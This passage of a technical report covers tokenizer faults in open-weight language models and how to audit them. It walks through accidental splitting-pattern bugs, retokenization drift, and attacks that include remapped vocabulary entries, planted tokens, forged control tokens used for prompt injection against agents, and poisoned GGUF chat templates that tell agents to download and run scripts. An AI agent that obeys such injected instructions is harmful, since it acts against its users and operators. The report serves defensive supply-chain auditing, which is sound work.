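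On June 11, 2024, a user reported on llama.cpp's issue tracker that the check had misidentified Llama 3 8B as Smaug, a model derived from Llama 3. According to grimjim, in *I've received a report of an issue with with loading these GGUFs*, a recent update had assigned Smaug's pattern to Llama 3 8B models. A reply in the same thread attributed the loading failures to older programs that didn't support that pattern. A loading failure is easier to notice than a file that loads with the wrong pattern.

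### What users noticed in Llama 3

Nobody seems to have published a controlled measurement of how much the Llama 3 fault affected the model's answers. Individual reports are hard to interpret because compression or a wrong chat template can also degrade a converted model's answers. In the thread *Anyone experiences quality degrade for math question*, a user got 11110 as the sum of 3333 and 777 and suspected the splitting pattern. With the proper chat template, an older file that still triggered the warning gave the correct answer, 4110. The older file was also less compressed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the missing pattern evidently didn't prevent the model from getting the sum right.

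A second fault was discovered after the repair. *Llama3 GGUF conversion with merged LORA Adapter seems to lose training data* describes a Llama 3 8B model that Sneakr had fine-tuned to have a new identity and a particular style of speech. The model behaved correctly in Python. After conversion to GGUF, it kept the style and humor but again said it was Llama, created by Meta.

Other users investigated by training a model to give a distinctive reply, a "fingerprint", whose absence would reveal a problem. In a comment quoted in *You think you could re-quant with the regex fix*, one user reported that changing the Llama 3 pattern in llama.cpp's source code restored the fingerprint on both CPUs and GPUs, with no change needed to the GGUF file. The commenter had tested only the fingerprint, so the new pattern may not have fixed everything Sneakr had noticed.

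raphaelbgr, in *fix*, found the original omission again in two conversion scripts for BitNet, a family of models with very low-precision weights. The scripts failed to record the correct pattern, so llama.cpp used its default, and the output was degraded or incoherent.

### Special tokens in Gemma and Yi

Land and Bartolo used the round-trip test to find the split HTML tags in Gemma, and Yi's tokenizer had the same fault. In both, the pre-tokenizer broke the tags up too early.

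The Gemma team fixed its tokenizer after the report. Google released Gemma in February 2024 and Land and Bartolo published their survey in May, so they found the fault within about three months. 01.AI, which develops Yi, advised people not to use the "fast" version of the tokenizer, one of two implementations in Hugging Face's software. That advice helps only users who see it. Land and Bartolo didn't measure how the split tags affected either model's answers.

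An unreachable entry doesn't always indicate a mismatch. If the developers trained the model with the same fault, the entry went unused in training too, and the model receives text tokenized as it was in training. Here, the Gemma fix and 01.AI's advice suggest that the error was in the released software.

llama.cpp has its own tokenizer code, so it needed a separate repair before it could handle Gemma's HTML tags and runs of spaces properly. Users had to convert their models again to benefit, according to llama.cpp's *llama : fix pre-tokenization of non-special added tokens*.

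A tokenizer's slow implementation can be the one that fails. In *use_fast=False tokenizer broken*, a user decoded four tokens from Mistral NeMo's vocabulary, including ".wizards" and ".RELEASE", and re-encoded the text. The fast version returned the same four tokens, while the slow one returned eleven because it used an outdated splitting pattern.

### Mistral's splitting pattern

Mistral Small 3.1, a later Mistral model, had a wrong pattern in the file that Hugging Face's Transformers library loads. Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* demonstrates the error with the word "The" in single quotation marks. Not counting the start marker, Mistral's own software encoded this text as three tokens (a quotation mark, "The" and another quotation mark), while Transformers produced four because it split "The" into "T" and "he".

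The wrong pattern includes a rule for English contractions such as "don't". It treats an apostrophe followed by "t" or "T" as the end of a contraction, so it separates the "T" in "'The'" from the rest of the word. The correct pattern has no such rule. It also splits names like "CamelCase" before the second capital, whereas the wrong pattern keeps them whole, so the error may have affected program code as well as quoted text.

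Mistral AI found a difference in less than 1% of tokens but didn't report how this changed the model's answers. The wrong pattern seems to have been in circulation for about eight months, since the model's name dates it to March 2025 and the identifier of the post explaining the error contains a timestamp from November 10, 2025. Mistral had given a general warning on at least one model page, where pandora-s, in *CVST Tokenizer Badger*, recommended Mistral's own software because the company's team hadn't tested the Transformers tokenizer.

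Developers who fine-tuned Mistral Small 3.1 through Transformers before the fix trained on the wrong tokens. Mistral AI expects fine-tuning to reduce the harm over time, though these models may learn more slowly or perform worse. A model that has adapted to the wrong pattern might do better if its users keep that pattern instead of applying the fix, but developers could find out only by testing that model.

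Transformers now has a setting that corrects the pattern, and it displays a warning to turn the setting on. The warning also appeared for people who weren't using Mistral models. One complained of seeing it a few thousand times while loading a Llama 3 tokenizer.

### Drift in agent training

The faults described so far affect a model after training. Retokenization drift happens during reinforcement learning, and it can happen even when the tokenizer works correctly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, software scores the result, and training makes the tokens the model sampled more or less likely.

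An agent's attempt at a task consists of many model replies and tool results. Agent software normally handles these as text, so a training system may decode the replies and encode them again later. If the model sampled a non-canonical token sequence, the system then trains the model on the canonical one instead.

vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of a model that writes "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", which the tokenizer later encodes as "HAV" and "ING". The trainer would adjust the probabilities of two tokens that the model never chose. Later tokens are affected too, because their probabilities depend on everything before them.

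Drift can also change the text itself. Software parses a tool call into a structured object and writes it out again, perhaps with different spaces. It may also correct the model's formatting mistakes, so training can't teach the model to avoid them. Different chat templates are another cause. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), which describes a training system called Miles, adds that the default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 drop any reasoning that came before the latest user message. Some agent software inserts user messages in the middle of a task, for instance to report terminal output, and the templates then drop reasoning on which the model had based its next steps.

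The clearest evidence of harm comes from He and Xie, who trained a math agent based on Qwen3-8B that could run Python code. The agent's reward at first rose similarly with and without exact token IDs, but without them training collapsed before step 50. A small discrepancy had a large effect, though this result covers one model and one kind of task. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes milder symptoms, such as occasional spikes in the training loss, and eventually an error about mismatched data sizes.

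The remedy is to keep the token IDs that the model sampled and never re-encode the text. vLLM made this easier in 2025 with version 0.10.2, which lets its server return token IDs along with the text. Each new tool result still has to go through the chat template, and adding one must leave the earlier tokens unchanged. Hugging Face tested 19 model families and found that this holds for all but Qwen3, whose template puts an empty reasoning block before a tool call but omits it once a result follows. Changing one line of the template fixes this.

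Models generally train only on canonical tokenizations, but when training uses the exact token IDs a model generated, some of those sequences are non-canonical. It is unknown whether this makes the model any better at refusing non-canonical requests.

### What the faults might do to refusals

The retokenization experiments suggest that most of these faults would have a small average effect on refusals. Randomly splitting a whole prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's benchmark score by about 12% of its usual value, and the Mistral fault changed less than 1% of tokens. But the effect could be larger on particular prompts. Split HTML tags matter mostly when a model reads web pages or code, whereas an error in the text that a chat template adds would affect every conversation.

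Sneakr's report is the closest to evidence about safety. The converted model lost one behavior it had learned in fine-tuning, kept another, and went back to describing itself as Meta had trained it to. Safety training is also a form of fine-tuning, so refusals added by a developer might disappear in the same way while the model otherwise seems normal. This is a guess based on one user's experience with a model's name. A developer could easily test it by running the same harmful requests through the model before and after conversion, with the same chat template.

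Drift in agent training could have a more lasting effect because it changes the weights, and correcting the token handling afterward wouldn't undo those changes. A model from a collapsed training run is unlikely to reach users, since its developers would notice the falling reward. A run with less drift might finish and produce a model that behaves slightly differently, including on requests it should refuse.

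### How long the faults lasted and how people found them

The table gives the best available estimates of duration. "Exposed by" includes tests that demonstrated a fault after someone had begun to suspect it.

| Fault | Duration | Exposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, missing pattern | At least 10 days for new conversions; over a month for some existing files | No clear record; the repair began with work on DeepSeek models |
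| Llama 3, wrong pattern after the repair | Unknown | A fine-tuned identity and a trained fingerprint that disappeared |
| Gemma, split HTML tags | About 3 months at most | Round-trip test on each vocabulary entry |
| Yi, split HTML tags | Unknown | The same round-trip test |
| Mistral Small 3.1, wrong pattern | About 8 months | Comparison with the publisher's own tokenizer |
| Drift in agent training | Start unknown; developers were still warning about it in May 2026 | Unstable training and comparison of token sequences |

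Of the faults with a known duration, the longest was in Mistral Small 3.1, and it changed few tokens. Even with the wrong pattern, the model could answer ordinary questions, so its users had little reason to suspect the tokenizer. Encoding a single quoted word with both programs was enough to show the error. Decoding the tokens would not have revealed it, because the wrong tokens spell the same text.

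Comparisons with a reference tokenizer also revealed a fault in Firefox, which includes a modified copy of llama.cpp. In *Some models in the Deepseek family cannot be run* (2026), vpollet applied Mozilla's modifications to a fresh copy of llama.cpp and ran its standard tests, which all passed except three tokenizer tests. One of Mozilla's changes had broken splitting patterns that contain Unicode characters, including the pattern for a DeepSeek model.

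In agent training, a strict comparison of token IDs can produce false alarms, because a model may validly write a word with different tokens than the tokenizer would use. LMSYS therefore compares control tokens exactly and the rest as decoded text. Its software tolerates differences in the model's own replies, which may not follow the template's format, but treats any other difference as a bug. Developers run the comparison on every supported model before accepting a change to the training code.

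## What a tokenizer audit can detect

Comparing token IDs with a trusted reference exposed several of the accidental faults in the previous section. A tokenizer audit can combine this comparison with other checks, depending on which of three things the auditor wants to know: whether the tokenizer file is the one the publisher released, whether it behaves like the tokenizer the model was trained with, or whether the whole system is safe when the model runs with it.

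A tokenizer can pass on one of these points and fail on another. Mistral Small 3.1 had a genuine tokenizer file that fitted the model badly. A user who corrects the file's splitting pattern improves the fit, but the file then no longer matches the release. A model with a genuine, well-fitting tokenizer can still readily answer harmful requests.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file into a short code, called a hash, and even a one-character edit to the file produces a different hash. If the publisher posts the hash of `tokenizer.json`, users can compute the hash of their own copy and compare the two. In NVIDIA's example, giving "deny" the ID of "allow" changes a few digits in the file, so the hashes no longer match. Swapping the two words' IDs also changes the hash.

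A posted hash gives little protection if an attacker can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature solves this by tying the hash to a private key that only the publisher holds. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the publisher signs a manifest that lists every file in the model package with its hash. The list can include the weights, configuration files and tokenizer.

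If *H* is the hash function and the package contains files *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, the manifest *m* and its signature *s* are

*m* = (*H*(*f*₁), …, *H*(*f*ₙ))

*s* = Sign(*m*, private key)

The user first checks *s* with the publisher's public key, which confirms that the manifest is genuine. The user's software then hashes each file on disk and compares the result with the manifest, and a single mismatch is enough to reject the package.

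CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition, notes that users can choose to verify only the files they need. This saves time with large models, but a user who verifies only the weights would miss NVIDIA's edit. Software that checks only the listed files would also miss an unlisted one, such as a second chat template. CoSAI suggests that model hubs could reject packages with unlisted components.

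CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. The second check would detect changes to the cached copy, a risk NVIDIA warns about. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) also recommends checking a model when it becomes an input to another model, as a donor does in a tokenizer transplant. Holmes describes software that automates the check on Kubernetes, a system for running applications on many machines, and stops a model from starting if verification fails.

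A valid signature shows who signed the files and that they haven't changed since, but not that the contents are safe. HiddenLayer cites the SolarWinds attack, in which malicious software libraries went unnoticed for months, partly because they had a valid signature. Someone who alters a tokenizer and publishes the model under their own name can likewise sign it correctly. Publishers can also sign claims about a model, such as its benchmark score, but the signature proves only who made the claim.

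### Signatures and converted files

GGUF files are often quantized, meaning that someone, usually not the model's publisher, has compressed the weights to fewer bits. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the publisher's signature on the original weights doesn't cover the compressed file. The person who compressed the model can sign the new file, but the signature would be equally valid if the file contained a backdoor.

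An auditor could instead repeat the compression and compare the results. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories, and none recorded all the software build details that their procedure requires. These details matter because processors and compilers can round numbers differently, which changes the compressed weights.

The tokenizer should be easier to check than the weights. When Liu and Tsai compressed one model on two kinds of computer, the weights differed in three of four compression formats, but the metadata block, where GGUF stores the tokenizer, was identical. However, the compression software had copied the tokenizer from an uncompressed GGUF file, so the copies would still have matched if that file's tokenizer had been tampered with. Their main comparison also left out the metadata, because the software can write local file paths there, so a model with an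 altered vocabulary could pass it.

To check the tokenizer, the auditor has to repeat the earlier step of converting the publisher's original files to GGUF. Liu and Tsai did this for one repository and reproduced its uncompressed file exactly, but only with the right version of the converter. A newer version produced the same weights but different metadata. Comparing the vocabulary entries directly would avoid false alarms from unrelated metadata.

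### Comparison with the base model's tokenizer

If a model has no useful signature, the auditor can compare its tokenizer with the tokenizer that the base model's publisher released. This is often possible because many models share tokenizers. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) found 412 distinct tokenizers across 1,345 text-generation repositories.

The auditor loads both files and lists every difference in the vocabulary, merge rules, added tokens and settings. NVIDIA's edit would appear as a single difference, with "deny" assigned token ID 3499 instead of 9772. This comparison ignores spacing and shows what the edit changed. A hash shows only that the file has changed, which can happen merely because someone saved it with different spacing.

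Legitimate changes can make the list of differences too long to inspect by hand. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes a tokenizer for Indian languages derived from OpenAI's o200k_base. Its developers cut the vocabulary from 200,019 entries to 131,072 and then replaced 2,372 of those. They report that 40,717 slots, or 31% of the new vocabulary, hold different entries than they did in the original. An auditor who found a suspicious entry among these would have to work out whether it had a legitimate purpose.

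Comparing how the two tokenizers encode sample text can narrow the search. In a test of BrahmicTokenizer, all 1,138 programming problems produced identical token sequences before and after the last set of replacements. This is good evidence that the replacements didn't affect ordinary code. But a sample reveals a changed entry only if the entry occurs in it, and a set of programming problems might never contain "deny". llama.cpp's check has the same weakness because it relies on one long test string. Encoding every vocabulary entry with both tokenizers would be more thorough.

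Customers of a hosted model usually can't see its tokenizer, but they may be able to see how many tokens each prompt uses. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) uses these counts to identify the model behind an anonymous service. Short prompts can produce false matches. Three unrelated model families seemed to match until the researchers tried longer texts. The company between the customer and the model may also alter the counts it reports. Even accurate counts would not reveal NVIDIA's edit, because "deny" is one token both before and after the edit.

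### One-to-one and round-trip tests

Some tests need only the tokenizer itself. The one-to-one test checks that no two strings share an ID. If *v*(*s*) is the ID of string *s*, the test requires that

*v*(*s*) = *v*(*s*′) only if *s* = *s*′

The round-trip test can start from text or from a token ID. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the text version, which encodes a sentence, decodes the result and checks that the sentence is unchanged. Land and Bartolo's version, described earlier, starts from an ID. The table applies the tests to NVIDIA's example and to the variant in which the two words exchange IDs.

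| | Original | "deny" shares the ID of "allow" | "deny" and "allow" exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID for "deny" | 9772 | 3499 | 3499 |
| ID for "allow" | 3499 | 3499 | 9772 |
| Text for 3499 | allow | Either word | deny |
| Text for 9772 | deny | None | allow |
| One-to-one test | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Round trip from text | Passes | Fails for one of the words | Passes |
| Comparison with the original | Passes | Fails | Fails |

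When two words share a token ID, the decoder can return only one of them. A test that encodes a word and decodes the result fails only for the other, so an auditor who tests just one of the words might miss the problem.

The exchange passes because the encoder and decoder make matching mistakes. Let π be any reshuffling of the IDs, so the altered encoder is τ′(σ) = π(τ(σ)) and the altered decoder is κ′(δ) = κ(π⁻¹(δ)). Then

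κ′(τ′(σ)) = κ(π⁻¹(π(τ(σ)))) = κ(τ(σ)) = σ

The result holds even if someone shuffles the entire vocabulary, so the auditor needs to have the original tokenizer or observe the model's behavior to detect the mismatch.

Both tests also raise false alarms on clean tokenizers. Two of Gemma 2's IDs decode to "q", for instance, so its tokenizer would fail a one-to-one test on decoded text. Testing the entries as the file stores them should avoid many such alarms, because redundant byte entries normally have their own names there. The BERT tokenizer in NVIDIA's example converts text to lower case, so "Deny" comes back as "deny" and fails the round-trip test even without tampering.

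Other irregular entries come from the tokenizer the developer started with. An automated audit of BrahmicTokenizer flagged 46 tokens as garbage, including broken characters, invisible formatting codes and fragments of HTML. All 46 were of types already present in its base tokenizer, o200k_base. An auditor can reduce such flags by running the same tests on the base tokenizer and looking only at new failures.

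This would also help detect HiddenLayer's edits, which replace the string for one ID. The new string is unique, so the one-to-one test passes. A round trip from the ID would probably fail, because the encoder would normally split the long replacement into several tokens. But many clean vocabularies already contain entries that fail this way, so an auditor without the original for comparison could easily miss one more.

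### Embedding indicators

Embedding indicators use a model's weights to find vocabulary entries that training missed, and they take little compute to run on many models. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) measured the length of every embedding row in 291 repositories. The researchers downloaded only each file's header and the bytes that held the embedding matrices. They couldn't scan some candidates because the repositories restricted access, used a different format or had very large matrices.

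These measurements can show that a token is likely to behave oddly, even if the tokenizer is genuine, but they can't reveal a remapped word. NVIDIA's edit doesn't change the weights, so rows 9772 and 3499 keep the same length and direction. Both words are common, so neither row should look under-trained.

Planted tokens are hard to detect because the attacker chooses their embedding rows and can make them resemble ordinary ones. This is why the scanner Magikarp missed most planted tokens in the tests described earlier.

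Counting vocabulary entries wouldn't reliably help either. Liu and colleagues added their tokens openly so other researchers could find them, but they warn that an attacker could reuse a reserved entry without changing the vocabulary's size. They conclude that auditing files alone wouldn't detect this. That seems too pessimistic if the donor is an altered copy of a well-known model, because comparing it with the publisher's files would show a new string or a changed row. If the attacker released the donor as an original model, auditors would have nothing to compare it with.

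### How a tokenizer registers its control tokens

An auditor can test whether ordinary text produces control tokens. Zhan and colleagues encoded the name of every added token twice, once with the `split_special_tokens` setting off and once with it on. If both returned the same single ID, the setting didn't protect that token.

They then checked whether an attacker could use the token. They built one prompt with the token's name in a message and one without it, and counted the token only if its ID appeared in the first prompt but not the second. This excludes markers that the chat template inserts anyway. The 33 configurations with unprotected tool or reasoning markers had between 1 and 19 such markers, with a median of 4. DeepSeek-V3.1 had 13 and Llama 3.1 had none.

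Yang and colleagues tested each name in more forms, such as inside a sentence, repeated, surrounded by line breaks, or written in unusual Unicode characters. These variations matter because a normalizer might turn an altered name back into the real one. Both teams skipped tokenizers that require running the repository's own code. An auditor would have to examine those separately. They may deserve more suspicion, because the code could change the text in ways the vocabulary file doesn't show.

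This check finds faults in genuine files. All 256 tokenizers in Yang and colleagues' audit converted the name of at least one control token into the token itself by default, so a file can have this fault even if its signature is valid or it matches the publisher's copy exactly. Conversely, this check would miss NVIDIA's edit, which involves two ordinary words.

### Safety evaluations with the shipped tokenizer

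The auditor has to run a safety evaluation to find out whether a model still refuses harmful requests, because the other checks don't show this. The evaluation has to use the exact tokenizer, chat template and settings that users will get. An evaluation with the publisher's tokenizer doesn't test a product that ships with an altered one, even if the weights are identical.

Zhan and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Attacks with identical text achieved their goal 22.5% of the time when the forged markers had reserved IDs and 6.7% when the tokenizer split them. An evaluator who split the markers would report less than a third of the attack success rate that users face under the default setting. A test of usefulness wouldn't reveal the difference, because the agent completed a similar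 share of its users' tasks, 26.6% with reserved IDs and 24.0% with split markers.

The choice of measurement can also hide a difference. An earlier study of Qwen3-8B concluded that reserved IDs didn't matter, because splitting the markers lowered the probability of the harmful tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues got nearly the same result with that measure, but when they had the model generate complete replies, the same kind of splitting reduced successful attacks by 54 percentage points. The earlier measure forced the model to begin a tool call, so it couldn't show how often the model would make one without being forced to.

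An auditor can run the evaluation once with the shipped tokenizer and once with the publisher's, then compare the results. Small differences may be noise. Zhan and colleagues found that replies varied between runs even when the software always picked the most probable token, because the order of calculations changed slightly. They ran each test three to five times and accepted a difference only if it was statistically significant in every run.

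The comparison will still miss a remapped word that the test prompts and replies don't contain. A standard set of harmful requests might never use "deny" in a way that affects the answer. An auditor who suspects a word can write prompts that use it, but would probably have to compare the files to know which word to suspect.

### Testing for planted tokens

A transplanted token needs its own test of the model's output. Liu and colleagues describe a check that also limits how often a token that passes could appear in replies. The developer chooses a small probability *q* and runs the model on a set of test prompts. If the new token's probability reaches *q* on a share δ or more of them, the developer rejects it. If the token passes, its chance of appearing in a reply of *T* tokens is at most

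1 − (1 − *q*)ᵀ + δ*T*

The first part covers ordinary positions in the reply, where the token's probability is at most *q*, and the second covers rare positions where it is higher.

If *q* is 1 in 100,000, δ is 1 in 10,000 and a reply has 256 tokens, the limit is about 2.8%. Confirming that so few prompts exceed *q* would take tens of thousands of test prompts. If a developer tests 256 prompts and none exceeds *q*, they could reasonably conclude only that δ is below about 1%, which puts the formula's limit above 100% and makes it useless.

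The guarantee also holds only if the test prompts represent real use. Even so, this check is better suited to finding planted tokens than an embedding scan, because the attacker can disguise the donor's row but needs the token to appear in the receiver's replies.

### Logging token IDs

NVIDIA recommends comprehensive logs. A useful log would record the token IDs that the model received and produced, the text that users and programs saw, and a hash of the tokenizer in use. Investigators could then decode the IDs with a trusted copy of the publisher's tokenizer and compare the result with the logged text.

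If "deny" and "allow" have exchanged IDs, the log shows that the user wrote "deny" and the model received 3499. Decoding 3499 with the deployed tokenizer gives "deny", so the record appears consistent. Decoding it with the trusted copy gives "allow", which reveals the change. The same check works on output, where the model might produce 9772, the original ID for "deny", while a program receives "allow".

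Logs of token IDs can also show when text in a user's message has become a control token, because a reserved ID appears inside the message. Investigators can run the round-trip test on logged prompts to find unusual tokenizations, though a failure is less informative in a model's own replies.

Logging doesn't prevent the first bad action, and it reveals a changed entry only when somebody uses that entry. It is most helpful for investigating an incident or checking that an evaluation used the intended tokens.

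### Coverage of the checks

The results in the table are for an auditor who has a trusted copy of the publisher's files wherever a check needs one. "Caught" means the check would normally reveal the problem, and "partly" means the result depends on the test prompts, the available originals or the particular fault. The round-trip column includes tests on both vocabulary entries and incoming prompts. Cells marked (E) are based on experiments or tests of real tokenizers, and the others are based on reasoning about how the check works. Only nine of the 63 cells are marked (E), and none of those nine concerns a remapped word.

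| Change or fault | Hash or signature | Comparison with publisher's tokenizer | One-to-one test | Round-trip test | Embedding indicators | Control-token check | Evaluation with logged IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remapped: two strings share an ID | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed | Partly |
| Remapped: two entries exchanged | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Partly |
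| Remapped: new string for one ID | Caught | Caught | Missed | Partly | Missed | Missed | Partly |
| Added: token planted in a donor | Partly | Partly | Missed | Missed | Partly (E) | Missed | Partly (E) |
| Control: text can produce the token | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught (E) | Partly (E) |
| Under-trained token | Missed | Missed | Missed | Partly (E) | Caught (E) | Missed | Partly |
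| Removed entry or merge rule | Caught | Caught | Missed | Partly | Missed | Missed | Partly |
| Wrong splitting pattern in a genuine file | Missed | Caught (E) | Missed | Partly (E) | Missed | Missed | Partly |
| Retokenized prompt | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Partly (E) |

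## Whether tokenizer audits belong in supply-chain security

Several security teams recommend auditing the tokenizers of downloaded open-weight models, although nobody has yet reported a real attack that used an altered tokenizer. Organizations have limited time to check a model, so whether an audit is worthwhile depends on how likely tampering is, what else the audit would find, and how much time and money it would take.

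### The argument for audits

The argument has five premises: the tokenizer file determines what a deployed system reads and writes, it is easy to edit, derived models inherit it, common scanners don't check it, and auditing it takes little effort.

The file's influence over input and output is well established. Divyanshu notes that an altered entry can change classification labels as well as chat replies and tool calls, so tampering could also affect a model that only sorts or moderates text. But nobody has measured how remapped entries affect refusals, so this premise is better supported for security in general than for safety training.

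The tokenizer file is also easy to edit. NVIDIA contrasts it with the weights, which people can't read or adjust by hand. This readability also helps defenders, because anyone can compare two tokenizer files line by line. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, describes models as binary black boxes, which is fair for the weights but not for the tokenizer file.

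The evidence on inheritance is thinner, because nobody has traced a tampered vocabulary through a family of models. The way people share GGUF files gives some idea of how far one could spread. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey from the software company Splunk, counted about 219,000 model files from more than 2,500 accounts in January 2026. A few accounts produce a large share of the files, so if one of them worked from an altered tokenizer, the change could reach many models. That concentration also makes auditing easier.

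Scanners mostly check for things other than tokenizer changes. Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). A typical `tokenizer.json` is far below that limit, while many GGUF files exceed it. The limit hardly matters for NVIDIA's "deny" example, because virus scans aren't designed to detect a word paired with the wrong token ID. However, anyone who has the publisher's original file can find the change without a dedicated scanner, using any program that compares text.

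Checking one model's tokenizer takes few resources, and checking a whole hub's could too. Hodgkinson fetched only about the first 20 MB of each file, which contains the metadata and should normally include the vocabulary. Doing this for one file in each of the 226,310 GGUF repositories that existed in November 2026 would mean downloading about 4.5 terabytes. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) puts their weights at 2.56 petabytes, more than 500 times as much. Safety evaluations take far more resources than comparing files, so not every kind of audit could be run this way across a hub.

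### The record of real attacks

Attackers use public model hubs. The Next Web (2026) reported that Protect AI, a security company that scans models in partnership with Hugging Face, had examined more than four million models. It found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, or about 1.3%, though a suspicious file isn't necessarily an attack.

The table gives four cases from 2026 in which someone published a malicious model or an imitation of one.

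| Case | What carried the attack | Reported reach | Would comparing vocabularies have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of an OpenAI release, May | A loading script that installed password-stealing software | Over 200,000 downloads | No |
| Two "uncensored" GGUF models, November | A chat template and a program stored after the weights | 1,946 downloads by November 27 | No |
| Three "uncensored" GGUF models from another account, November | A chat template aimed at agents | 482 downloads by November 27 | No |
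| Fake Llama model built by an AI agent, November | Python code that ran when the model loaded | No real victim found | No |

The first case comes from HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). The middle two are the campaigns Düzgün found in the November scan described earlier. The last comes from the security company JFrog. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes JFrog's findings.

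The larger November campaign shows why one check at download isn't enough. The attacker uploaded the two files on November 22 and 24 with harmless chat templates and replaced the templates on November 26. Anyone who downloaded a file before the replacement received the hidden program but not the instruction that led users to start it. An auditor who approved the early version and allowed automatic updates would have received the dangerous template later.

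In the other campaign, a common phrase in the user's message triggered the template to add a false system instruction telling an agent to download and run a script. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The attack also required the model to obey the instruction and the agent to have permission to run commands.

Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories. According to Faisal, the download count had reached 2,807 by November 28. The next day, a copy of one model was still available on Ollama, another distribution service. KIberblick compared hashes to confirm that it was the same file, without downloading the model. A hash can therefore identify a known malicious file as well as confirm a trusted one.

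### Whether the November scan examined tokenizers

The scan's results concern chat templates and hidden bytes. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the scan parsed 572,184 templates. gguf-radar, the free tool Düzgün released with the results, checks templates and looks for data after the weights. Neither check would detect two vocabulary entries with swapped IDs, and Düzgün's summary of the findings doesn't mention vocabularies. The five malicious models therefore can't be used to estimate how many tokenizers attackers have altered, and the scan isn't good evidence that they have altered none.

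Other large surveys also focus on chat templates. Hodgkinson collected metadata from about 156,000 GGUF files and narrowed it to roughly 50 distinct chat templates worth reading. He found no malicious ones and called template poisoning "plausible but currently unexploited". The documentation for *c4nary*, another scanning tool, describes a test on 137,698 templates from 192,032 repositories. *Canary*, which appears to be the same project, lists 24 malicious templates among about 185,000 models, though some of the templates may be researchers' own tests.

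Hodgkinson's method could also work for vocabularies. An investigator could group identical vocabularies and compare each distinct version with the publisher's original it most closely resembles. Until somebody does this, the absence of known cases is only weak evidence that tampering is rare.

The history of template attacks suggests that the absence of reported tokenizer attacks may not last. The security company Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* later tested such attacks on 18 models and four programs for running them. Hodgkinson found no real attacks in January 2026, but Düzgün found some that November, sixteen months after the first demonstration. However, Huang and colleagues demonstrated tokenizer backdoors in 2023, and more than three years have passed without a reported attack. Attackers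 may not have noticed the method, or they may have easier ones.

### Easier routes for an attacker

One objection to tokenizer audits is that someone who can change a tokenizer can often change other files instead. The four cases in the table support this objection, since all of them relied on code or chat templates, which give an attacker more control than a remapped tokenizer entry does.

One reply is that better defenses against malicious code may push attackers toward files that contain only text. Model formats have already become more restrictive. Düzgün notes, for example, that the software that loads SafeTensors files rejects extra data after the weights. JFrog's *GGUF SSTI* identifies only one publicly known case in which loading a GGUF template led to dangerous code execution, and that case affected old versions of a single library. The November attackers got around such limits by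 having the model ask a person or an agent to run the command. Tampering with the vocabulary would be another way to attack without putting code in the model package, but there is no sign yet that attackers have started doing so.

A stronger reply is that an audit doesn't have to treat the tokenizer separately. A signed manifest can cover every file in a package, so including the tokenizer adds almost no work. The objection then applies only to tokenizer-specific tests, which take time a security team could spend on something else.

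Restricting what an agent can do is one such use. Holmes recommends limiting its tools and the secrets it can reach, which would reduce the harm from an altered tokenizer, template or set of weights. It would also have helped against the November campaign that targeted agents. An organization that neither audits tokenizers nor restricts its agents may do better to start with the restrictions. They don't help when the harm is a wrong answer, such as when a model reads "deny" as "allow" and advises a person accordingly.

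### Users who want refusals removed

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it to stop refusing, and many people share the results. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". Tokenizer audits have little value for preventing this kind of deliberate misuse of open weights, because they do nothing to stop a person who wants such a model.

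The objection leaves out people who didn't agree to the change. A company may choose a model because it refuses certain requests and then offer it to the public. If the company unknowingly installs an altered tokenizer, its evaluation of the original model may no longer apply. An audit helps the company know which system it is running, whatever level of refusal it prefers.

The November attacks illustrate this distinction. All five models were advertised as uncensored or something similar, so the people who downloaded them presumably wanted fewer refusals, but they didn't ask for a program that could steal their passwords or for hidden instructions to their agents. These users may need audits more than others because, as KIberblick notes, uncensored versions often don't come from the original publisher, and the user has to trust whoever modified the model.

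### Services that control their own tokenizers

Most customers of a hosted model never handle the tokenizer file, so advice to audit it is of no use to them. Audits therefore make sense only for organizations that run models, including companies that host open-weight models for others.

A host of that kind still gets its tokenizer file from outside. One altered copy could affect all its customers, who would have few ways to find out. They could ask the company which checks it performs, and specifically whether it verifies the tokenizer when the model loads. OWASP's verification standard for AI systems, *AISVS*, has a chapter on supply-chain security for models and recommends using its requirements when evaluating vendors.

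A company that develops its own model and tokenizer faces less risk from malicious uploads. An intruder or a build error could still alter the tokenizer file, so it is reasonable to check the file's hash at loading. The company has less need to compare the file with an outside reference, because it has the original.

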